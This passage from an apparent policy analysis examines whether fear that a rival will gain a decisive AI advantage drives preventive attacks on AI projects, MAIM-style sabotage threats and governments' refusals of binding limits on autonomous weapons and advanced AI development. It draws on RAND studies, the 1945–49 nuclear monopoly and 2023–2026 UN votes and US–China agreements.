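Attacking is the better choice for a government when s × a × u × L is greater than K. Here s is the chance that the attack works, a is the chance that the rival would otherwise gain overwhelming power, u is the chance that the rival would use that power against the government, L is the loss if it did, and K is the loss from attacking, including retaliation. Suppose s and a are both 0.5, L is 100 and K is 15. If u is 0.5, an attack prevents an expected loss of 12.5, which is less than the 15 it causes. If u rises to 0.9, the attack prevents an expected loss of 22.5 and becomes the better choice. The threshold is a u of 0.6. A government can therefore come to favor attack solely because it changes its opinion of what the rival would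 do with its technology, even if the technology stays the same.

The other terms can cancel the effect of that fear, as these invented cases show.

| Case | s | a | u | Loss prevented | Cost | Attack pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate fear | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 15 | No |
| Strong fear | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 22.5 | 15 | Yes |
| Strong fear, but limits halve the rival's chance of gaining the power | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 11.25 | 15 | No |
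| Strong fear, but the rival spreads out its facilities | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11.25 | 15 | No |
| Strong fear, but retaliation would be severe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 22.5 | 40 | No |
| Strong fear and cheap, unreliable sabotage | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 9 | 5 | Yes |

Sabotage can therefore be worth attempting even if it will probably fail, as long as the state loses little by trying. A military strike on a nuclear power is much harder to justify.

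Attacking may be better than doing nothing and still be worse than other options. With strong fear, a government that does nothing expects to lose 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45. Attacking halves that to 22.5 but adds a loss of 15, for a total of 37.5. Suppose racing would add a loss of 5 and reduce the rival's chance of gaining overwhelming power to 30 percent. The total would then be 32, so racing would be better than attacking, if we ignore the risk of losing control of the AI. Limits that meant giving up 10 in benefits and reduced the rival's chance to 20 percent would be better still, with a total of 28. But if the rival could cheat and still had a 40 percent chance, the total under limits would be 46, which is worse than doing nothing.

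Fear is most likely to lead to attack when a state can't catch up, doesn't trust the proposed limits, and has an easy way to reach its target. A state that is far behind may meet the first two conditions but not the third.

Levy argues in *Preventive War* that even a modest change in the balance of power can provoke an attack if it would take the rival across an important military threshold. His clearest example is acquiring nuclear weapons. A government that believed AGI would give a decisive strategic advantage might see it as a similar threshold. But researchers still disagree about what would count as AGI, whereas intelligence agencies have some idea of what a nuclear test looks like.

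A preventive attack differs from a pre-emptive one, in which a state strikes because it thinks the other is about to. Fearon compares pre-emption to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. AI could increase this danger if it greatly favoured whoever struck first. But Fearon thinks a first-strike advantage rarely causes a war by itself, because rivals often live peacefully for years with the same weapons. It mostly leaves them fewer bargains that both would accept when some other dispute arises.

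Some people are already discussing preventive attacks on AI projects. The analyst Jacob Stokes has written that if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI, the US government should consider military strikes on the data centres behind it, possibly before China had finished. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But neither host country had nuclear weapons, and the fighting had already begun, so the bombing is weak evidence about whether a state would start a war with a nuclear power over AI.

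### RAND's study of preventive attack

The most direct research on this question comes from RAND. Its report *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* grew out of a working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed the conditions that push states towards preventive attack and applied the list to three scenarios involving AGI. They asked what continued rapid progress would mean for international stability, without forecasting whether AGI is coming.

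The framework's four main variables, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, are the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well different preventive strategies would work, what those strategies would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. These overlap with the terms of the inequality, but the last also affects one of them. A government that expects to fight sooner or later has less to lose by fighting now, which in effect lowers K.

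Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think it would be highest if leaders expected AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, to shift the balance of power quickly, and to give whoever adopted it first a lasting lead. The case for racing rests on the same beliefs, so a speech making that case could persuade one government to build faster and another to consider an attack.

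They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's, even though the state without AGI has more to fear. Before anyone has AGI, a government would have to risk war over a technology that might arrive late or prove disappointing. A state that already had AGI would know much more about what it stood to lose, and might be able to use the AI to make an attack easier or more reliable. If the finding is right, a state that is behind has reason to fear attack just as it starts to catch up.

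The study relies on judgement because nobody has fought a war over AGI, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is less reassuring. It applies Fearon's theory to the same problem and finds a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. The two findings are compatible to some extent, since even a low probability of war between nuclear powers would be a significant risk.

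*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, run over several sessions, in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal processes. This is some evidence of how beliefs affect policy, but people who are already hawkish may also be readier to believe in such an advantage, so the exercise can't show that the belief caused the advice.

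The RAND findings create a dilemma for people who advise governments. Leaders who are fully convinced that AGI will decide who rules the world are the most likely to attack over it, but keeping policymakers ignorant sounds irresponsible. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, asks whether it is better to teach them how powerful AI may become or to say little and hope for the best.

### Threatening sabotage to prevent dominance

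Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, a name modelled on the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert interference and, in the extreme case, launch a military strike on its data centres. Since each state would expect this, none would make the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the AI superpowers are already in this situation.

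Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduces the work of the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who pointed out that the most dangerous shifts in power usually result from a decision to arm. If a rival can see that decision, it can threaten to attack, and the first state has no reason to arm. Peace then holds even though neither side trusts the other's promises. But if a state can arm in secret, its rival may attack on suspicion, even when the state is not arming. Debs and Monteiro applied this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which no active nuclear weapons programme was found.

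MAIM therefore needs governments to see one another's AI projects fairly clearly. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that if AI took months or years to become superintelligent, China would probably have time to notice and respond. A sudden leap, such as a major new algorithm, could catch it by surprise, though steady progress so far makes such a leap less likely.

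The right trigger for sabotage is also unclear. In an interview with Lawfare, Hendrycks conceded that the definition of AGI "keeps changing". Superintelligence is a higher threshold, but by the time everyone agreed that a project had reached it, sabotage might be too late. A state that acted earlier might be attacking an ordinary commercial project.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND paper by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), assesses the strategy, and MAIM in particular. It identifies the comparison with mutual assured destruction as one of the strategy's weakest points. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, so peace continues as long as both sides do nothing. Under MAIM, a state has to strike first, based on its own judgement of what a rival is building. The rival might see this as an unprovoked attack.

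The threat also has to be believable. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, another forum essay, notes that countries have little reason to slow down if they don't expect anyone to sabotage their projects, and that most critics doubt the threat on political grounds. Beijing might not be willing to risk nuclear war by bombing an American data centre. If AI can't overcome nuclear deterrence, as IAPS suspects even an early superintelligence might fail to do, Beijing could decide that the project wasn't worth bombing. MAIM works best when governments are convinced that coming second means subjugation, which is also when a mistake would be most dangerous.

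Hendrycks and colleagues can answer some of these objections from their own proposal. A government could begin with sabotage milder than bombing, and states would agree in advance which responses would follow which actions. The proposal would also put data centres far from cities, so an attack would kill fewer people, and use inspections to help distinguish acceptable projects from bids for dominance. Their best reply is that rivals will be tempted to sabotage a threatening project whether or not anyone approves, so governments may as well make the process predictable. IAPS separates this prediction from the question of whether MAIM is a good goal, since a critic can think MAIM would be a terrible policy and still expect some sabotage.

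The prediction has some problems too. American and Chinese companies have gone on building larger systems, which suggests that they don't expect rival governments to stop them, though they may think they are still below the threshold. States could also respond to the threat of sabotage by hiding and protecting their projects, which would make the threat less effective and agreements on AI harder to check.

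Two alternatives rely less on attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Mueller, one of the three RAND critics, later wrote "AGI Rideout" (2026) with David Frelinger, also for RAND. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against fast-changing AI weapons, regardless of who reaches AGI first. In the inequality, these measures would reduce both the chance that an attack on the United States would work and the loss from coming second.

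This plan conflicts with MAIM because an American AI industry that could withstand sabotage would also be free to seek dominance. Beijing would have to believe that the United States only wanted protection, which is the same commitment problem.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

Burdette and Demelash consider the most dangerous case to be one in which a state attacks to preserve a monopoly. The closest historical parallel is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted until August 1949. During that period, the United States faced a hostile rival with an opposed form of government, knew that its advantage would end, and could have attacked first.

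The United States first tried to prevent a nuclear race by agreement. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect every country. Violators would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs, but only in stages and after the control system was working.

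Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, and then work out the details of control. The commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Moscow could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it had effectively no chance of being adopted.

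Each government had asked the other to go first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory while the United States still had the bomb. If the United States had then backed out, it would have kept its weapons and known much more about Soviet targets. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some. President Harry Truman wrote to Baruch that July that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm against the United States.

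The historian David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that when Stalin refused, he didn't expect an early war and worried less about conquest than about the United States using its monopoly to force concessions on the postwar settlement. This is very close to Fearon's idea that a weaker state fears the peace it will have to accept. Stalin also had other reasons to refuse. Inspectors would have seen how weak and closed his country was, and without a veto he would have faced a United Nations in which the United States had most of the votes. He had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Holloway doubts that any American offer would have made him give it up.

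Britain voted for the Baruch Plan, but in January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a British atomic bomb. They feared the Soviet Union, doubted that the United States would always protect them, and wanted Britain to remain a great power, but they did not fear American conquest. A government can therefore want the decisive weapon of its time without expecting the country that already has it to attack.

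Several prominent people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. In early 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any potential enemy's nuclear facilities before they became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, told the American ambassador that the West should demand a Soviet withdrawal from eastern Germany and threaten to destroy Soviet cities. Russell and Churchill both came from a democracy and thought waiting would be more dangerous.

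The Truman administration never adopted their advice, and the inequality helps to explain why. An attack was unlikely to succeed. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947, and it didn't know where all the important Soviet nuclear plants were. By 1949 it had about 170 bombs, but that May a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon concluded that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The committee also thought the Soviet army could still advance into western Europe, so the losses from an attack would have been very high.

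The danger didn't look urgent either. American intelligence thought the Soviets would most likely have their first bomb in 1953, but they tested one in August 1949. If the administration had planned to attack at the last safe moment, it would have waited too long. A government that relied on MAIM would face the same problem with AI, although large data centres may be easier to find than Stalin's secret nuclear plants were.

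Moral objections mattered too, but it is hard to say how much. In NSC-68, a major strategy review in April 1950, officials rejected preventive war partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and partly because they doubted it would succeed. That September, Truman called preventive war the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries.

Even as a means of pressure, the American atomic monopoly achieved less than Stalin had feared. It didn't get the Soviet army out of eastern Europe or stop him from blockading West Berlin in 1948. When it ended, the United States chose to race, and in January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead.

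## What governments have accepted and refused, and whether the claim explains it

If governments resist limits because they fear conquest, they should most firmly refuse limits that would take away their chance of a decisive advantage and worry much less about others. Their resistance should grow as the rival appears stronger or more hostile, and they should at least sometimes cite fear of the rival as a reason.

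Other explanations lead to different predictions. A government that wants a weapon because it works in battle will resist limits on it even if the weapon could never subdue a nuclear power, and so will friendly governments that build the same weapon. A government that worries about cheating will accept rules only if it can check that others follow them. If a government refuses limits because of pressure from AI companies or arms makers, its position should match what they ask for. A government that doesn't think AI is dangerous will see no benefit in limits, whoever its rival is. A government that only dislikes being legally bound will make commitments in a nonbinding statement that it would refuse to make in a treaty.

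A government can have several of these motives at once, so most refusals fit more than one explanation. The useful cases are those in which the explanations predict different decisions.

### The Geneva conference on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to review it. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, had wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them, and around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press, citing Reuters.

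The CCW works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. After overnight talks, its members agreed only to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A group of government experts will develop the text and recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, insisted that the path to a binding agreement was "still open".

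Khaama Press names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of a binding mandate. Russia went furthest, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation was stalling on purpose, while the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept. But the United States also proposed taking five years over the negotiations, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which summarizes the Guardian report. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

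The positions of the other countries are more surprising. China, Iran and Ukraine said they supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which also relays The Guardian. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey opposed new binding law and wanted a non-binding agreement instead. (France's position may have been softer than this. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* describes a French attempt to combine binding and non-binding rules.)

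Fear of a rival regime could still explain some of this. Japan and South Korea are close to China and North Korea, and might want autonomous weapons to defend themselves. But China was open to a treaty, and one that also bound China would have removed part of the danger they face.

Ukraine's support is harder for the claim to explain. Ukraine has more reason than almost any other country to fear conquest by an autocratic neighbour, because Russia invaded it in 2022, and it depends heavily on drones. If fear of conquest reliably made states refuse, Ukraine should have been among the firmest opponents. Its support may have carried little risk, since it could expect Russia to block a treaty anyway, and it also needs the goodwill of European governments, but fear of conquest still did not make it reject a treaty in public.

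### Why armies want these weapons

Military usefulness explains the list of opponents better than fear of a rival regime does. Antena 3 describes South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany as developers of AI-based weapons, and the United States, Russia and Israel also develop them. These countries have different political systems and several are enemies of one another, but all would lose weapons they are building.

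The negotiations support this explanation. In late September RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates had removed a clause from a draft UN text after spending about 15 hours on changes to it. The clause would have required a person to check AI-identified targets before an attack. If the United States had mainly feared Russian AI, it might have welcomed a rule that slowed Russian targeting as well as its own. It apparently cared more about its own speed, though it may also have expected Russia to cheat.

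That speed has already been valuable in war. Antena 3 reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the 2026 war, and that the United States and Israel have used AI targeting systems there and in Gaza. A thousand targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds. Many officers could check targets at once, but a rule requiring them to check each one carefully would still mean a large staff or a slower campaign.

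The opposition also predates the present race for superintelligence. In 2018, 26 of the 88 countries at talks in Geneva wanted to ban autonomous weapons, but Russia, the United States and Israel did not, according to Saint-Petersburg.ru's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов остались без поддержки в ООН*. Russia said that existing international rules were enough. At the next CCW review conference, in 2021, the American delegation pointed to the weapons' benefits, including precision, according to a Reuters report carried in Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*. By then 68 states wanted a legal instrument.

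Between 2018 and 2026 the US government became much more worried about Chinese AI and introduced sweeping controls on chip exports, but its position on a binding weapons treaty hardly changed. If the claim were right, American resistance should have risen with the fear, but it was already high when the fear was much weaker.

A dislike of binding law could also explain this history. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that in 2021 the American delegation said it preferred a non-binding text, while Russia didn't want to commit itself in advance. But both countries, along with China, accepted the CCW's binding 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently. Blinding lasers had little military value compared with autonomous drones, which suggests that a state's dislike of binding law depends partly on how much it wants the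 weapon.

### How states voted at the United Nations

In Geneva, one country could block an agreement, so others that opposed it did not have to say so. Votes in the UN General Assembly show each government's position more clearly. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on resolutions before the full Assembly does. Neither vote creates binding law.

| Resolution and vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
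|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Autonomous weapons, General Assembly, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Autonomous weapons, General Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Military AI, General Assembly, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command systems, General Assembly, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |

In the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, governments asked the CCW to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In October 2026 the First Committee in New York approved another resolution, which the International Committee of the Red Cross describes as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. A month later in Geneva, only around 100 countries pressed for binding rules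 soon, so dozens of the governments that had voted for negotiations did not insist on a binding treaty there.

China's position has varied. It abstained in 2023, when India and Russia voted against, according to the United Nations. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. In 2025 China neither opposed nor abstained on the resolution on military AI, and it was not among the nine states that opposed the resolution on nuclear command systems. In 2026 it said it was open to a protocol on autonomous weapons.

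That openness may commit China to very little. In a 2022 working paper, China defined unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout a task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in whom they kill, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want a weapon with all five traits. If China still uses this definition, it could support a ban on such weapons and keep building almost every autonomous weapon it wants.

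The United States voted for the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, as *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reports, but in 2025 it voted against the resolution on military AI, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The 2025 resolution's main practical step was to hold informal talks in Geneva. A government could attend those talks without giving up any advantage in AI, so fear of conquest is a poor explanation for the American vote.

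Other American votes that autumn suggest a simpler explanation. President Donald Trump had returned to office that January, and his administration was also voting against UN disarmament work that had nothing to do with AI. A resolution on the report of the UN Disarmament Commission passed by 168 votes to one, with the United States opposed. The United States also cast the only vote against a paragraph in a resolution on the UN's disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific. Both votes appear in the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025).

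Most governments voted to demand that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Five of the nine are usually counted as democracies and four as autocracies, so regime type is a poor guide to how a state would vote.

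Whether a state has nuclear weapons is a much better predictor of its vote. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Only three of the UN's other 184 members voted against it.

These states didn't necessarily want machines to launch their missiles. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had jointly promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The resolution also covered command and communications systems, which include the networks that carry warnings and orders. It called for human control "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a goal that nuclear powers don't like to see raised. A government could therefore agree with the resolution's central idea but object to its wording, or to other countries making rules for its arsenal.

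### What Washington and Beijing have promised about military AI

The United States and China have found it easier to make promises to each other. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their public accounts of the meeting. They set no penalties for breaking the commitment, and without inspections neither could check whether the other was keeping its word.

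The claim can easily explain this agreement, because the agreement doesn't limit the race for better AI. Both governments were willing to make a promise that nobody could verify, so worries about verification can't explain why governments refuse limits in general. They may not need verification when a promise requires them to give up little and protects both sides from a terrible accident.

Support has followed a less clear pattern at REAIM, a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, around 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a modest call to action. Israel attended but did not sign, and the organisers had not invited Russia. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 governments, including the United States but not China, endorsed a longer "blueprint". At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026,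 only 35 of the 85 governments present signed a declaration of 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China did so.

None of these declarations was binding, so dislike of binding law can't explain why China stayed out of the second and third or why the United States stayed out of the last. Each country's political system also stayed much the same while its decisions changed. China may prefer the UN, where it has a Security Council veto and many friendly governments, to a process started by American allies. The American decision fits the Trump administration's broader dislike of international rules on AI.

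One remark at A Coruña gives the claim some support. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves relative to their adversaries. His reasoning is close to the claim's, but he was talking about ordinary military disadvantage rather than conquest, and the Netherlands signed the declaration anyway.

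### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi discussed military AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the CCW talks in Geneva. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

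These two statements describe different limits. If a person must be involved in every military decision, an army can't let a drone choose and attack a truck by itself. If the requirement covers only the launch of a major operation, a general could approve an offensive and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets. "Involved" is also vague. It could mean studying each target or pressing a button once at the start.

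The Chinese account is vaguer still. The state news agency Xinhua said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, 2026), which doesn't mention military decisions. China may have agreed to what Bessent described and chosen not to emphasise it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a more specific promise. In 2024, by contrast, both governments used nearly the same words about nuclear weapons.

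American diplomats in Geneva didn't treat the understanding as a step towards a treaty. According to Antena 3, they told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, but still hesitated to accept a binding agreement. Dislike of binding law explains this well, because Washington was willing to endorse the principle but reluctant to make it law. Fear of a rival explains it less well. If the United States had believed China's promise, it should have wanted to make it binding. If it didn't, Bessent had little reason to present the promise as a major achievement of the trip, apart from the usual political wish to return from a summit with something to show for it.

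Bessent said the agreement would not affect competition for AI supremacy, and that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This fits the claim's prediction that states will make undemanding promises about use while refusing burdensome limits on development. But the danger he named was cyberattack, which is much less serious than conquest.

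### An incident channel but no slowdown

The claim should best explain governments' decisions about limits on developing the most capable AI. In September 2026, lawmakers and AI industry leaders urged Trump to use his Washington summit with Xi to pursue a safety framework, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). Before the meeting began, Trump ruled out negotiating limits. He wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice).

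Xi sounded more cautious at the White House, though none of the remarks reported here was an offer to slow down. He said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, and that competition should be healthy and "kept within bounds". Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’* also quotes him as saying that competition should be a race to catch up with one another rather than a wrestling match. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in China's official account of the talks, Xi proposed continuing the dialogue and working together to prevent the misuse of AI.

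The United States and China did agree to create a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would next meet by November, but that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Triolo told VOA that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

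In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the purpose was to avoid misunderstandings, exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keep human judgement "firmly in command". He expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI there, but press reports of the summit do not describe a separate session of officials. It is unclear whether the promised November session took place or whether the incident channel is ready to use.

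Shared danger probably made the channel possible. After the July attack on Hugging Face, Australia blamed an OpenAI agent for a breach of a government health data portal, VOA reports. If an agent did something similar to a Chinese hospital, Beijing might mistake an accident for an attack. A warning could prevent that mistake without slowing either country's research. Such a channel is arms control in Schelling and Halperin's broad sense.

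### Why neither government will slow down

American officials have given several reasons for refusing broader limits. Trump has dismissed warnings of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax" and argued that the United States must keep its lead over China, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

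The "hoax" remark matters because disbelief in the danger is enough to produce a refusal. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, even a tiny prize will tempt a government that counts the shared harm from catastrophe as zero. A president who thinks the danger is imaginary can therefore refuse just because he thinks leading in AI would be good for the economy, even if he doesn't fear conquest.

His reference to China fits the claim, but a government might want a lead for other reasons, such as deterring a war over Taiwan, selling more AI services, or gaining prestige. Officials rarely say what they think would happen if the United States came second. Bessent's remarks also sound more confident than frightened. He thought China was "probably many years behind" in chips, and a government that believes it is far ahead can refuse limits simply because it expects to win.

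Trump's timing is further evidence against a purely fear-based refusal. A government that would hold back if it could trust its rival should want to know what assurances the rival can offer, but Trump rejected limits before Xi had spoken. His refusal looks more like that of a government that wants the advantage for itself or sees no danger. A defender of the claim could answer that Trump thought no Chinese promise was worth hearing because China could break it later. That is possible, but the defender would then have to explain why his administration wanted Chinese promises about military AI two months later. The best explanation is that the United States would lose much less if China broke those promises.

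China's reasons are harder to find, because its leaders have praised cooperation without explaining why they won't slow down. The closest thing to an explanation is the complaint in state media that Anthropic's proposed slowdown would preserve American dominance. That would be a reason to refuse whether or not China feared conquest. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said that China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up.

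The evidence that industry pressure explains these refusals is mixed. Some of the most powerful people in American AI asked for a safety framework that September, and Trump didn't give them one. If he were simply following the leading companies, we would expect him to have been more willing to negotiate. But other companies may have wanted the opposite, so lobbying could still have influenced him. Arms makers' interests have been more consistent. Stern attributed Russian and American opposition at the 2021 conference partly to the importance of their arms industries.

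### Comparing the explanations

The table lists the main limits that governments considered between 2024 and 2026. In the last column, "best fit" means the explanation that accounts for most of the pattern with the fewest extra assumptions.

| Limit | Supporters | Opponents | Stated reason | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding treaty on autonomous weapons | About 100 states; China, Iran and Ukraine open to a protocol | United States, Russia, Israel; several US allies prefer a non-binding text | Opponents say existing law is enough, non-binding rules are better, or the weapons can be precise | Military usefulness, with dislike of binding law |
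| UN talks on military AI (2025) | 167 states | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Burundi | The vote itself required none | For the United States, hostility to UN disarmament work |
| Human control of nuclear command systems (2025) | 118 states | Six nuclear-armed states and three others | The vote itself required none | Nuclear powers resisting outside rules |
| Human decision on nuclear use (2024) | United States and China | Neither | To avoid a shared danger | Low cost to both sides |
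| REAIM principles (2026) | 35 states | United States and China did not sign | Dutch minister: states fear limiting themselves against adversaries | Unclear; perhaps military usefulness and distrust of the forum |
| Human involvement in major military operations (2026) | United States; China in vaguer words | Neither | To keep AI under human control | Low cost and vague wording |
| Dialogue and incident channel (2026) | United States and China | Neither | To avoid misunderstandings | Shared danger at low cost |
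| Slower development of advanced AI | Some lawmakers and AI industry leaders | United States; China has made no offer | United States: the risk is a "hoax", rules hamper innovation, and it must keep its lead | Disbelief and desire for the lead; fear of conquest is possible |

The claim partly fits the pattern. Washington and Beijing have accepted promises that leave their AI programmes alone, but neither has agreed to slow its programme down. However, a limit on development would also cost companies a lot of money and be much harder to check than a rule about who may order a nuclear launch, so any explanation based on cost or cheating predicts the same pattern. The pattern shows that governments care about what they would lose, but it doesn't show that they fear conquest.

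The claim is worse at explaining governments' positions on weapons. They have fought hard over a limit that has little to do with a decisive advantage, and American allies that have no reason to fear each other have taken the same side. We could stretch the claim to fit by arguing that drones might one day help disarm a nuclear power, but then almost any weapon would count as part of a decisive advantage, and the claim could no longer be tested.

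Whether verification problems would block an agreement remains mostly untested, because the American and Chinese governments have so far refused before reaching that question. None of the reasons reported from Geneva concerned cheating, and Trump and Xi had not got far enough to discuss how anyone would check a slowdown. Verification could still defeat an agreement later if both governments ever wanted one.

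### Whether refusal follows regime type

The fear that a rival regime will use AI for conquest first mostly doesn't explain which limits governments have accepted and refused. Democracies and autocracies both voted against the 2025 resolutions on military AI and nuclear command. In Geneva, most of the named opponents of binding law were democracies, and China and Iran were among the states open to a protocol. Russia fits the image of an autocracy that obstructs limits, but Israel and the United States also opposed a binding mandate.

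Changes within a country are more useful than these lists, because much else about the country stays the same. Argentina wanted to ban autonomous weapons in 2018. In 2025, after electing a very different president, it voted against the resolution on nuclear command systems and abstained on military AI. The United States also changed direction after an election. V-Dem has downgraded it but still classes it as a democracy, and its votes changed much faster than its political system. A country's votes seem to depend more on who governs it than on whether it is a democracy.

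This doesn't refute the claim completely, since the claim is about how rival regimes see each other. Democracies and autocracies could both refuse limits out of fear of each other, and their records would then look the same. A better test is whether states are more willing to accept limits with friendly regimes than with hostile ones. There is some diplomatic evidence that they are not. The United States stayed out of the A Coruña declaration, whose signatories included several of its closest allies, and made a bilateral promise about military AI with China nine months later. But the declaration contained 20 principles and the promise only one, so the comparison is imperfect.

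### What stated reasons can't prove

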